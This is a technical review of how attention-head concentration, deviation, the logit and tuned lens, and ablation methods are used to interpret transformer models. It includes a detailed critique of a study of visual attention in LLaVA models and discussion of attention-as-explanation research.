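In-context learning is a model's use of patterns in the prompt, for example to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in it. Adler and colleagues measured the average deviation over all heads on four kinds of prompt, in GPT-2 and Google's Gemma-2-2B.

| Prompts | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, partly repeated | 0.46 | 0.54 |
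| Five examples of a task, then a new case | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary web text | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Random tokens before any repetition | 0.29 | 0.41 |

Deviation is highest where the model has to use the prompt to predict the next token. But in GPT-2 it doesn't distinguish web text from random tokens, even though token order matters much more in web text. Shuffling the tokens raised the prediction loss by 2.53 nats for web text and 0.20 nats for random tokens. Among prompts of the same kind, deviation was almost useless for predicting how much shuffling raised the loss. It is better at separating these four designed groups than at measuring in-context learning in an individual text.

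Adler and colleagues ranked the heads by averaging each head's output over all occurrences of a query type and comparing the average with the prediction. The 20 heads that deviated most included three induction heads and five name movers, two of which earlier research had identified as backups. They also included five heads in layers 1 and 2 that copy information about a token's position, and three of these ranked highest. A high score is therefore a reason to examine a head, but it doesn't identify the head's function.

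Previous-token heads scored near the bottom. The mean field predicts their attention badly in any single row, but the average output over many occurrences of "York" matches the average over the words that usually precede it. Duplicate-token heads also scored low. The induction heads and name movers depend on information from such heads, so a low score doesn't mean a head is irrelevant to in-context learning.

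A further test compared the same heads on ordinary text and on text in which a 128-token passage occurs twice. On ordinary text, which rarely contains exact repetition, induction heads were in the bottom third for deviation within individual rows. On the second copy of the repeated passages, this deviation rose by 0.48 to 0.64 in four heads, more than in any others, and fell from 0.395 to 0.166 in one of the position heads. A ranking from ordinary text alone would not have shown how strongly the induction heads respond to repetition.

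The blog experiment described earlier found no shift in the concentration of GPT-2's induction heads when a prompt repeated a name. The prompts were different, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, a head that switches from one sharp target to another would show a large change in deviation but little change in entropy.

### How the result depends on the corpus

The mean field describes how a head typically attends on one corpus, so text unlike that corpus can raise the deviation by itself. In GPT-2, the part of the deviation due to unusual attention was 0.22 for random tokens and 0.18 for web text. Adler and colleagues attribute the higher value to the random tokens being unlike the corpus. Code could have a high deviation from a mean field computed on prose for the same reason.

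They tested how well the averages transfer between OpenWebText, another web collection called FineWeb, Wikipedia, and books published before 1919. They used each collection's corpus mean field *P* to predict the average residual-stream vector of each token type at every layer of GPT-2. They compared these predictions with the real averages on every corpus, using cosine similarity after subtracting the overall mean. On FineWeb, predictions from OpenWebText scored 0.912, almost the same as the 0.913 for predictions from FineWeb itself. On the old books, predictions from OpenWebText scored 0.841, compared with 0.895 for predictions from the books themselves and 0.745 for a baseline that ran each token type without any surrounding text.

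These results show that the averages transfer well between similar kinds of English prose, but not that the deviations of individual heads do. None of the four corpora is a code collection, and the 1,000 most common types on the web would probably cover less of a code file, leaving more of the attention in the combined entry for other types.

Two baselines are reasonable for comparing prose and code. One is a mean field from prose, applied to both datasets. It shows how far the head departs from its usual behavior on prose, but part of the deviation on code will reflect the difference between the two kinds of text. The other is each dataset's own mean field, which shows how much the head depends on the particular context within each kind of text. This hides changes in the head's usual behavior between datasets. For example, a head that always attends to nouns in prose and to brackets in code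 could have a low deviation on both. It is worth reporting both versions, and estimating each mean field on different documents from those used to measure deviation.

### Checking which tokens receive the attention

Another way to find changes that entropy misses is to rank the tokens by the attention they receive. Tokui and colleagues did this to compare a head before and after further training. On the same text and for the same query, they ranked all visible positions by attention weight, replaced every rank above *K* = 10,000 with 10,001, and computed the correlation between the two lists of ranks:

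$$\rho_K = \mathrm{corr}\big(\min(r_j, K+1),\ \min(r'_j, K+1)\big)$$

Here *r*_j and *r*′_j are the ranks of position *j* before and after training. The cap removes differences in order among tokens that receive little attention.

They used the measure on models with about 600 million parameters that divide the same total width among many narrow heads or a few wide ones. After training on long texts, models with heads of width 256 and 512 had similar attention entropy but scored 35.5 and 41.2 out of 100 on a retrieval benchmark, so similar concentration doesn't imply similar retrieval performance. The rank correlation didn't explain the gap either. It differed little between head widths and didn't consistently follow the retrieval scores.

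The high cap may be part of the reason. If a query can see 32,768 tokens and the most attended one falls below rank 10,000 while the others keep their order, the correlation is still about 0.9998, even if that token contained the answer. A much smaller cap is better for detecting changes among the top tokens. With 1,000 visible keys, swapping the top five tokens with the next five gives a correlation of 0.999999 without a cap and about zero with *K* = 5.

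This method requires the same text in both conditions, because position 30 in a novel has no counterpart in a code file. It can compare a document with and without a prompt template, or before and after someone changes a name in it. For two different datasets, a researcher can rank token types instead. The researcher estimates *W* separately on prose and code, keeps the types that are common in both, and correlates their values for the same head and query type. A low correlation would suggest that the head's preferences differ between the datasets, provided that the same correlation between two halves of the prose is high.

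Comparing whole attention matrices also requires the same text, and the result depends on the text's length. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained the same small language models repeatedly from different random starting points. They matched each head in one run with the head in the same layer of another run whose attention matrices had the highest cosine similarity to its own on a fixed set of prompts. Similarity fell sharply as the prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Bali and colleagues attribute this to more variable interactions between tokens in longer prompts.

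Part of the fall could come from the causal mask. Compare a head that always attends to the previous token with one that always attends to the first token. Their rows are identical for the first two positions, because the mask lets the first token attend only to itself and the second token's previous token is the first. All their later rows differ. Their similarity is therefore 0.4 (2/5) on a 5-token prompt and 0.04 (2/50) on a 50-token prompt, although neither head behaves differently on the longer one.

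## Adding the logit lens: a study of visual attention in nine models

The comparisons so far can show that a head's attention differs between two datasets, but not how the difference relates to the model's answers. The logit lens can help because it turns a vector from inside the model into a prediction over tokens. In *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024) combined the lens with a concentration score to study how nine models attend to images. They wanted a description of heads that would hold across datasets, but apparent errors in their formula and tables make it hard to tell whether they found one.

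### From an intermediate vector to a prediction

A blogger called nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in the post *interpreting GPT*. GPT-2 makes its prediction by normalising the residual-stream vector after its last layer and multiplying it by the final matrix, the unembedding matrix. The resulting token scores are called logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same steps to the vector from an earlier layer, skipping the later layers.

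Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, express this as a formula. If *h*_ℓ is the vector that enters layer ℓ, *F*_j is what layer *j* adds to the stream, and *W*_U is the unembedding matrix, the model's logits and the lens's logits are

$$\text{logits} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{j \geq \ell} F_j\Big] W_U, \qquad \mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\, W_U$$

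In other words, the lens replaces everything the remaining layers would add with zero.

Suppose, in an invented example without normalisation, that the stream has four entries. The first three are the logits for "one", "two" and "three", and the unembedding matrix ignores the fourth. After layer 5 the stream is (1, 0.5, 0, 2), so the lens gives "one" the highest probability, 0.51. The later layers then add 2 to the second entry, and the model's final output gives "two" a probability of 0.77. If the later layers added that 2 because of the fourth entry, the stream already contained the answer after layer 5, but in an entry that the lens ignores.

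When nostalgebraist tried the lens on GPT-2, the early layers gave nonsense or guesses of roughly the right kind, and the middle layers often came close to the final prediction. One intermediate guess after "model with 175" was "million". In a passage that repeated a phrase about "plasma", "plasma" became the top guess only in the very last layers, even though GPT-2 could have copied it from the previous sentence.

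The top guess is a coarse measure, so *interpreting GPT* also tracks how the model's final guess ranks at each layer. In the invented example, "two" ranks second after layer 5 and first at the end.

The lens is not guaranteed to work. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and undo the rotations at the end, which would leave its predictions unchanged but make the lens useless. According to nostalgebraist, models tend to keep the same coordinates because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. Training also usually penalises large weights, which encourages many small changes rather than a few big ones.

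### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues found the logit lens unreliable for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token rather than a plausible next token.

They also found that the lens systematically favours some tokens over others. To measure this bias, they averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, once for the lens and once for the model's final predictions. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages diverged by 4 to 5 bits. A divergence of 4 bits means that the lens's probabilities for the tokens the model predicts are too low by a factor of 16 on average (a geometric mean). By comparison, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model diverged by 0.0068 bits. A change in a token's probability from one layer to the next may therefore come from the lens's bias rather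 than from progress towards an answer.

One cause is that the later layers may add much the same vector whatever the input, and the lens leaves this vector out. Another is that the way a model represents information drifts from layer to layer. The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix *A* and vector *b* for each layer, together called a translator:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

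Belrose and colleagues trained the translators to match the model's final predictions, without changing the model. The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens and had much less bias. Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well for Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it. This is useful for studying the LLaVA models discussed below, because several of them contain a version of Vicuna. However, the transfer tests used only text.

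A translator is trained to predict the model's final output, so it might use information in the stream that the model doesn't use. To check this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most influenced the tuned lens and removed them from the model's vectors. These directions also tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output.

### Reading one head's output

The lens can also read the output of a single head, because the residual stream is a sum. Let *o*_h be the vector that head *h* adds, and *s* the number by which the final normalisation divides the whole stream. Ignoring the other details of normalisation, the head's direct contribution to the logits is

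$$z_h = \frac{o_h}{s}\, W_U$$

Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, used the logit lens on heads to compare where they attend with what they write. They studied ESM-3 and ESM-C, two models that predict a hidden amino acid in a protein. In each test protein, one segment occurs twice, sometimes with small differences, so the model can find the answer in the other copy. For each head, they applied the lens to the output at the hidden position, turned the logits into probabilities *P*, and computed the entropy of this distribution over the vocabulary *V*:

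$$\text{vocabulary entropy} = \frac{-\sum_{t \in V} P(t) \log P(t)}{\log |V|}$$

A low value means that the head favours a few tokens. Pomerants and colleagues sorted the heads that consistently helped with the task into three groups. The table compares this value with normalised attention entropy for those heads.

| Heads | ESM-3: attention entropy | ESM-3: vocabulary entropy | ESM-C: attention entropy | ESM-C: vocabulary entropy |
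|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attend at a fixed distance | 0.324 | 0.478 | 0.306 | 0.602 |
| Induction heads | 0.537 | 0.150 | 0.503 | 0.445 |
| Favour certain amino acids | 0.765 | 0.564 | 0.706 | 0.650 |

In both models, fixed-distance heads have the most concentrated attention, but induction heads have the most concentrated predictions. This makes sense if fixed-distance heads mainly prepare information for later layers, as Pomerants and colleagues conclude. But attention entropy is an average over all queries, while vocabulary entropy comes only from the hidden position, where induction heads may attend more narrowly than elsewhere.

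Vocabulary entropy also depends on the scale of the head's output. With four tokens, logits of 2, 0, 0 and 0 give a value of 0.66, and logits half as large give 0.91. Dividing every head's output by the same *s* therefore results in a high vocabulary entropy for a head that writes very little. Normalising each output separately removes this effect, but then a head that writes almost nothing can have as low an entropy as one that determines the answer.

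Pomerants and colleagues also measure copying directly. They find the token that receives most of a head's attention from the hidden position, then check how much the head's output raises the probability of that token. This distinguishes heads that copy what they attend to from heads that attend just as narrowly but write something else.

### Nine models and a counting task

All nine models in the study by Bi and colleagues belong to the LLaVA family, which adds vision to existing language models. An image encoder turns a picture into vectors, and an adapter converts these into visual tokens that the language model can process alongside the question. Most of the models use 576 visual tokens per picture, though LLaVA-1.6 can use up to four times as many. The models have between 3.8 and 13 billion parameters, and their language models come from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Phi families.

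Most of the analysis uses PointQA, a set of counting questions with answers from 1 to 7. Some questions name the objects to count, as in "How many people are in the picture?", while others are vaguer, as in "How many beings are there?". Bi and colleagues used three types of question, each with and without a box drawn around the relevant part of the picture. They averaged across 5,700 samples with about 650 tokens each, 576 of them visual.

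For each head, the researchers took the attention row from which the model predicts the digit. They added up the weight on all the visual tokens and, separately, on those inside the box. Attention to the visual tokens was high in the first layers, fell, rose again in the intermediate layers and then tapered off, although a few heads near the output attended strongly to them. Drawing the box made little difference, but naming the object activated some additional heads.

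These totals need a baseline because a head that attended evenly to every token would give 89% of its weight to the picture. That share would rise to about 96% with 1,500 visual tokens and 70 text tokens. Bi and colleagues attribute part of the higher visual attention in LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B to its larger number of visual tokens.

### Why did attention differ on other benchmarks?

The pattern of attention was similar across models on PointQA but not on other benchmarks. Bi and colleagues also tested MMBench and SEED (general visual understanding), POPE (recognizing whether an object is in the picture), and Q-Bench (low-level vision). On MMBench and POPE, the distinctive patterns appeared mainly in the first few layers.

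The supplement to the conference version, *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2025), uses the lens to look for an explanation. It tracks the rank of the model's final answer from layer to layer, as nostalgebraist had done. The answer settled only near the last layers on PointQA's general questions, but within the first few on the other four benchmarks. The paper concludes that the models stop attending to the picture once they have confirmed the answer, and that counting requires them to "look twice".

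This explanation is plausible, but the format of the answers could produce the same result. Suppose that after a few layers a model's ranking of answers reflects only the kind of answer the question requires. The final answer would already rank first or second on POPE, where the answer is yes or no, but could rank anywhere from first to seventh on a counting question. The rank would therefore seem to settle earlier on POPE, even if the picture had not yet affected the ranking for either question.

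Running the lens on the same questions without the pictures would help test this. Another option is to track the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no". If this difference is the same whatever the picture shows, the answer can't have settled on the basis of visual information.

It's also unclear how reliable the lens is for these models. Bi and colleagues cite the tuned-lens paper for their method but mention no translators, so they probably used the ordinary logit lens. If so, a bias towards common answer tokens could make some answers rank highly in early layers. Comparing the results with those of a tuned lens would show whether this happened.

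Even a reliable logit lens would show only when the answer becomes readable, not why attention to the picture falls. The model might attend less to the picture because the answer has settled, or the answer might settle because no new visual information is arriving. The type of question could also affect both attention and when the answer settles. One could separate these possibilities by hiding the picture from all heads after a given layer and checking whether the later predictions change.

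The lens can also miss visual information that hasn't yet reached the position where the model predicts the answer. An early head might move details of the picture to a word in the question, and a later head might then move them to the answer position. The lens would not detect those details at the answer position until the later head had acted.

### What the concentration score measures

Since attention weights alone gave inconsistent results, Bi and colleagues added a concentration score:

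$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum_j \alpha_j \log(\alpha_j + \epsilon), \qquad C = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{H}}{\log_2(N + \epsilon)}$$

This looks like the usual one minus normalised entropy, where *N* is the number of tokens, apart from a small constant ε that avoids the logarithm of zero. But the first logarithm has no stated base and the second has base 2. If the first is the natural logarithm, as in most programming languages, uniform attention gets a score of 1 − ln 2, or 0.31, instead of 0. The project page of Bi and colleagues gives the same formula. The mismatch may be only a misprint, and checking the code would show whether it is.

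Mixing the bases compresses all the scores into the range from 0.31 to 1 but doesn't change their order. The order can change, however, when the score is part of another formula. Bi and colleagues rank heads by

$$\text{Score} = w\,\big(1 + C \cdot f(l)\big), \qquad f(l) = \frac{k}{l + \epsilon} + a e^{-bl}$$

where *w* is the weight on the visual tokens and *f* is a function of the layer number *l* that favours early layers. Suppose *f* is 1, and compare a head with *w* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.9 with a head with *w* = 0.65 and *C* = 0.45. With consistent logarithms the first head scores slightly higher, at 0.95 compared with 0.94. With mixed logarithms the second is clearly ahead, at 1.05 compared with 0.97.

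The paper doesn't specify whether the weights on the visual tokens are rescaled to sum to one before the entropy calculation, which is potentially a more serious problem. Without rescaling, a head can score highly just because it puts little attention on the picture. The table shows this for a head that spreads its visual attention evenly over 576 tokens.

| Weight on the picture | Rescaled, consistent logarithms | Not rescaled, consistent logarithms | Not rescaled, mixed logarithms |
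|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |

Only the rescaled version measures how narrowly a head attends within the image. With the whole attention row, a head that puts most of its weight on an attention sink would also score highly.

### Is the result consistent across datasets?

For each model and dataset, Bi and colleagues plotted every head's total visual attention against its concentration. They report that each model's plots look similar across the five datasets, especially for the 13-billion-parameter models. They also report that models whose heads attend more narrowly tend to perform better, but the models differ in size, training and image resolution, any of which could affect performance.

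The evidence that the datasets give similar results is mostly that their plots look alike. If the weights aren't rescaled, less visual attention raises the concentration score, which could produce a downward slope in every plot. Similar plots can also hide changes in individual heads. If two heads swapped places between PointQA and POPE, the plots would look identical.

One of the study's two numerical comparisons is a correlation between models, which was above 0.8 within a family and below 0.1 between families. It uses only PointQA's general questions, so it doesn't measure consistency across datasets. The low correlation between families isn't surprising, because there is no particular reason to expect heads with the same layer and head number in unrelated models to behave alike.

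The other comparison covers the five datasets. It uses the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into another. If the points are the heads in the plots, this distance, like the plots, doesn't show whether two heads have been exchanged. In this comparison, POPE differed markedly from the other benchmarks for LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, which is evidence against consistency in that model.

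One could test whether concentration helps by correlating the heads' visual attention between two datasets, doing the same for their concentration scores, and comparing both results with the correlations between two halves of one dataset. According to one figure caption, adding concentration gives a pattern similar to attention weight alone.

### What happened when heads were removed

Bi and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring heads to see whether the models needed them. They divided each model's layers into thirds and took the top heads from each third. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B lost without various heads from the first third.

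| Heads removed | MMBench | POPE | Q-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 9.72 | 16.07 | 1.23 |
| Top 20 | 27.64 | 41.47 | 21.22 |
| Top 30 | 61.65 | 66.10 | 48.56 |
| Top 50 | 70.74 | 75.17 | 60.47 |
| 20 others | 1.21 | 2.82 | 0.74 |
| 50 others | 10.17 | 16.07 | 1.23 |
| 80 others | 28.36 | 41.47 | 21.22 |
| 100 others | 61.47 | 65.56 | 48.56 |

On MMBench, removing the top 20 heads lowered performance by 27.64 points, while removing 20 others lowered it by 1.21. A gap that large would be hard to explain by chance, and there is a similar one for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The results suggest that the score can be used to identify heads that are necessary for the models' performance, at least in the early layers.

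However, the table repeats five values exactly. On POPE and Q-Bench, the losses without the top 10 heads are the same as those without 50 other heads, and the losses without the top 20 are the same as those without 80 others. On Q-Bench, the loss without the top 30 also equals the loss without 100 others. Five matches to two decimal places seem more likely to be a copying error than a coincidence. The table doesn't show which rows are right.

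A second table, which compares the three thirds of the layers, doesn't match the first. In the first table, LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B has baseline accuracies of 75.44 on MMBench and 85.27 on POPE. The second table lists those baselines for LLaVA-1.5-7B and gives the newer model 73.61 and 79.67. Removing the newer model's top 20 early heads lowers its POPE accuracy by 41.47 points in the first table and 29.71 in the second, but the first table lists 29.71 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Swapped column labels could explain some of these differences but not all, because the remaining baselines don't match either.

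Even if the reported results are accurate, they don't show that the top heads are specifically visual. LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B gets only about 10% of the POPE questions right without its top 50 early heads, whereas always answering "yes" without seeing the pictures would get about half right. Removing the heads therefore damages more than the model's ability to use images, and the model may no longer be giving valid answers at all.

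The layer function *f* may be partly responsible. Layer numbers start at 0, so in the first layer *k*/(*l* + ε) becomes *k*/ε, which is very large if ε is small. With *k* = 1, ε = 0.001 and *a* = 0, a head with a concentration of 0.5 has its visual attention multiplied by 501 in layer 0 and by only 1.5 in layer 1. The top 20 early heads could then all come from the first layer, which has 32 heads, while 20 random early heads would be spread over about ten layers. Removing most of the heads in one layer could do far more damage than removing two heads from each of ten layers. The paper gives no values for *k*, *a*, *b* or ε, so it's unclear how much this affected the selection.

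In the second table, removing the top 20 heads in the middle third of the layers lowered the two models' POPE scores by 10.58 and 15.34 points, compared with 1.55 and 2.91 for 20 random heads from the same layers. This also casts doubt on the lens result, because the middle heads should matter little if the answers to POPE questions settle in the first few layers. Either the middle layers still contribute to the answer after its rank has settled, or removing these heads disrupts an answer that is already there.

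Bi and colleagues conclude that as many as 100 late heads could be removed with little effect, which would reduce the computation needed to run the models. That seems to depend on which heads are removed. Removing just the top 20 late heads lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MMBench by 6.56 points. When they report in the supplement that accuracy stays relatively high without 100 heads, they are referring to random heads.

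### Heads that point and heads that write

Later studies of visual heads examine the heads' outputs as well as their attention. *Counting Circuits* (2026) applies a lens to single heads while a model counts objects in pictures, a task much like PointQA. Of 784 heads, 43 passed the paper's threshold for importance when removed. Some of these heads attend relatively little to the picture, but their outputs often encode the correct number. Others give more than half of their attention to the picture without directly encoding a number. A score based on visual attention, like that of Bi and colleagues, would tend to select the second type and miss the first.

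Which layers appear important may also depend on the method. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) estimates how much each head helps move information from the picture to the text, and finds that heads in the middle and late layers are crucial. This may be consistent with the large losses from removing early heads, because a model may need those heads to process its input before later heads can move useful information.

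An ordinary logit lens can't show everything a visual head writes, because no single token stands for a particular picture. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a small network for each head to identify a picture from the head's output. They gave four models several pictures and a question about one of them, such as the only one with a zebra. They call a head a "pointer" if it attends most to the right picture, and a "writer" if the trained network can identify that picture from the head's output.

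The best pointer in each model chose the right picture 87% to 92% of the time, compared with 18% by chance. But the top 100 pointers and the top 100 writers shared only 35 to 47 heads. In a model with 1,000 heads, two random sets of 100 would share about 10, so the two properties are related but far from interchangeable. Park and colleagues found that removing heads in both sets did the most consistent damage. This matters because a trained network can find information in a head's output even if the model never uses it.

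Even studies that rank heads only by attention can select very different ones. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, used different methods to rank the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by attention to the relevant part of a picture, then compared the top 100 heads from each method.

| What changed | Heads in common (median, or range for the first row) |
|---|---|
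| Nothing (two random halves of the data) | 96–99 |
| Pictures (comics or photographs) | 84 |
| Type of question | 55 |
| Positions from which they measured attention | 49 |

Switching from comics to photographs made much less difference than measuring attention from other positions. Bi and colleagues measured it only from the last position before the answer. When Kadir and Sonntag hid the picture from heads selected at that position, it did no more damage than hiding it from random heads in the same layers. Hiding it from heads selected at the words of the question did more damage than hiding it from random heads. The test used a different model and a score without concentration or layer terms, so it doesn't directly refute the earlier masking results. It also left the heads' attention to text intact, which makes general damage to the model less likely. *HAWK* (2026) hides visual tokens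 from selected heads in the same way and reports a consistent pattern of effects across seven benchmarks.

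## Testing whether concentrated heads matter

A head can attend to a single token without affecting the model's answer, so researchers need a separate test of whether the head matters. They usually use ablation, in which they remove the head's output or replace it with something else, then measure how the model's behaviour changes. The result depends on the replacement and the data used. The evidence so far doesn't support treating concentration as a sign of importance, although concentration does give some information about which heads can be removed with little effect.

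### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a dataset. Resampled ablation replaces it with the head's output on another input, chosen at random.

Suppose a head's only effect is to add a number to the logit of the right answer, and that this number has mean μ and variance σ² over the dataset. The average squared change in the logit is then

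$$\underbrace{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}_{\text{zero}}, \qquad \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{mean}}, \qquad \underbrace{2\sigma^2}_{\text{resampled}}$$

The factor of 2 arises because the original output and its replacement both vary. Two invented heads show how much the choice can matter.

| Head | Zero | Mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 3 on every input | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds 2 on half of the inputs and −2 on the rest | 4 | 4 | 8 |

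The constant head matters more under zero ablation, even though it carries no information about the input. Later layers may still rely on the constant, so removing it can damage the model. The head's importance is zero under the other two methods.

In their review of the field, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) note that mean ablation reduces the risk of creating internal states that never occur in normal use. Some risk remains because a mean can be a value the head never produces, as with the head that adds 2 or −2, whose mean output is 0. Resampling always uses a real output of the head, but that output may not fit the rest of the current input.

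The dataset matters for the same reason. Suppose a head writes nothing on prose and adds 4 to a logit on every code input, a simplified version of the Llama-2-7B head that is dormant on Wikipedia. On code, zero ablation lowers the logit by 4. Mean ablation leaves it unchanged if the mean comes from code, and lowers it by 2 if the mean comes from an equal mixture of code and prose. The mixed mean also raises the logit by 2 on prose, where the head normally does nothing. A report of mean ablation should therefore name both the data used to compute the mean and the test data.

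A head can matter even if removing it has little effect. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads perform the same function, removing either one may do little while removing both does a lot. Later components can also compensate for a missing head, as the backup name movers in GPT-2 do.

### Equal entropy and unequal effects in TabPFN

In TabPFN-2.5, the model for tables, two heads in the same layer have almost the same normalised entropy but very different ablation effects. Gupta and colleagues separately ablated each head that links columns, three in each of 18 layers, on the two datasets for which they had measured entropy. One dataset has three features, and its target is the third feature added to the product of the other two. The other has 50 features, and its target is the square of their sum. The table shows the results for the first layer, layer 0, with effects in standard deviations.

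| Head | Entropy, 3 features | Effect, 3 features | Entropy, 50 features | Effect, 50 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0.22 | Near 0 | 0.22 | Near 0 |
| Head 2 | 0.22 | 0.076 | 0.24 | 0.066 |

On the three-feature dataset, head 2 in this layer has about five times the effect of any other head in any layer. The effect was almost the same with 64 samples (0.078) as with 512, so it isn't due to chance in one batch.

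Gupta and colleagues conclude that selective attention isn't sufficient for a head to be necessary, and these results support that conclusion. In an appendix they also call selective attention a necessary condition, but their data seem to contradict this. Head 1's normalised entropy has a reported minimum of 0.63 on the 50-feature dataset, yet ablating the head in layer 17 has an effect of 0.035. That is only about half the effect of ablating head 2 in layer 0, but far more than the effect of ablating the concentrated head 0 there.

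Entropy was no better at locating the layer where head 2 matters most. Gupta and colleagues also used activation patching, which runs the model on an altered input and pastes in a head's output from the original input. If the prediction moves back towards the original, that output carries relevant information. The table shows where each method's most extreme value for head 2 occurred.

| Dataset | Lowest entropy | Largest patching effect | Largest ablation effect |
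|---|---|---|---|
| 3 features | Layer 6 | Layer 6 | Layer 0 |
| 50 features | Layer 6 | Layer 13 | Layer 16 |

Entropy and patching identify the same layers for three features but not for feature 50, although the paper describes the two methods as converging. For feature 50, head 2 has fairly low entropy in layer 13 (0.31), but pasting in its original output there moved the prediction in the wrong direction, by 18.5% of the gap. Patching and ablation needn't agree either, because patching tests what a head's output can restore, while ablation tests what the model loses without it.

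The paper doesn't specify what replaces an ablated head's output. If the replacement is zero, part of the effect of ablating head 2 could come from removing a constant that the head adds on every sample. The paper also doesn't report the length of each head's output vector, so head 0 may simply add very little, like the inactive heads in language models.

### Do attention weights explain predictions?

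In 2019, before most work on individual heads, researchers debated a similar gap between how much attention tokens receive and how much they affect predictions. As Kadem and Zheng recount, Jain and Wallace (2019) showed that attention weights very different from those a model had learned could produce identical predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019) found that removing the tokens with the most attention often made little difference. If these findings hold, a map of attention weights is weak evidence of what the model used.

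Different attention weights can give the same output. Suppose three keys have scalar values of 0, 1 and 2.

| Weights | Output | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1.10 |

The output is the same whether attention is on one key or uniform. In a real head, values have more entries, but there are usually more keys too. With 1,000 keys and values of 64 entries, a change to the weights has to satisfy only 65 equations to keep the output the same, one for each entry and one to keep the sum of the weights at one. That leaves at least 935 independent directions in which the weights could change slightly without affecting the output.

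In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each input, with the rest of the model fixed, so a trained model might never produce such weights. They instead trained whole models to match the original predictions with different attention weights. They then gave the weights from both kinds of model to a simpler network that processed each word separately. The original weights helped this network more than the alternative ones, which suggests that the original weights contained real information about the words.

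They also trained models whose attention was always uniform. On some of the datasets, these models did about as well as the originals. Learned attention wasn't needed there, so its failure to explain predictions on those datasets proves little.

Kadem and Zheng credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with distinguishing plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, which correctly predict what happens when someone intervenes in the model. Concentrated attention makes explanations more plausible, because it is easy to tell a story about a row with 0.95 of its attention on one sensible word, but it doesn't make those explanations more faithful.

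The uniform-attention test is the part of the dispute most useful for a concentration score. Ablating a head shows whether its output matters, but testing whether its concentration matters requires changing the attention weights while keeping the values. A head's output can matter even when its concentration doesn't. If all the value vectors were nearly the same, making attention uniform would hardly change the output, but removing the output could still ruin the prediction.

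### Replacing attention with a fixed pattern

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, ran a test of this kind to make training more efficient. They trained a language model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads. Halfway through training, they averaged each head's attention matrix over a sample of texts and replaced the head's attention with a compact approximation of that average. A replaced head uses the same attention weights for every text but applies them to the current text's values, so its output still varies.

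To choose heads, they measured how much each attention matrix varies between inputs. For one query position, adding up the variance over the keys gives, for a large sample,

$$\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(\alpha_j) = \text{mean of} \sum_j \alpha_j^2 \;-\; \sum_j \bar{\alpha}_j^2$$

where ᾱ is the mean row. The sum of the squared weights is one divided by the Rényi-2 effective number of keys, so broad attention limits the variance. If every row has an effective number of 100, the variance can't exceed 0.01. Concentrated attention allows a high variance but doesn't guarantee one, as three invented heads with 100 visible keys show.

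| Where the query attends | Entropy (nats) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly to all keys | 4.61 | 0 |
| Always to the previous token | 0 | 0 |
| To one key, chosen at random for each input | 0 | 0.99 |

A fixed pattern would work perfectly for the previous-token head and very badly for the head whose target changes, although their entropies are equal.

Li and colleagues replaced the 144 heads of a trained model one at a time and measured the immediate rise in loss. For 118 heads, the compact pattern was close enough to the average to be included. Among these, variance had a rank correlation of −0.80 with normalised entropy, so heads with broad attention did tend to vary less. Variance had a correlation of 0.72 with the rise in loss. Controlling for the layer left this almost unchanged, at 0.73. Controlling for entropy as well reduced it to 0.54, so variance contains information about the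 rise in loss that entropy lacks.

They don't report how well entropy alone predicts the harm from holding a head's attention constant. If entropy's correlation with variance is still about −0.80 within layers, the other figures imply that its correlation with the harm is about −0.59, and close to zero after controlling for variance. On this rough estimate, holding attention constant does more harm in concentrated heads because their attention changes more between inputs, and their concentration itself adds almost nothing.

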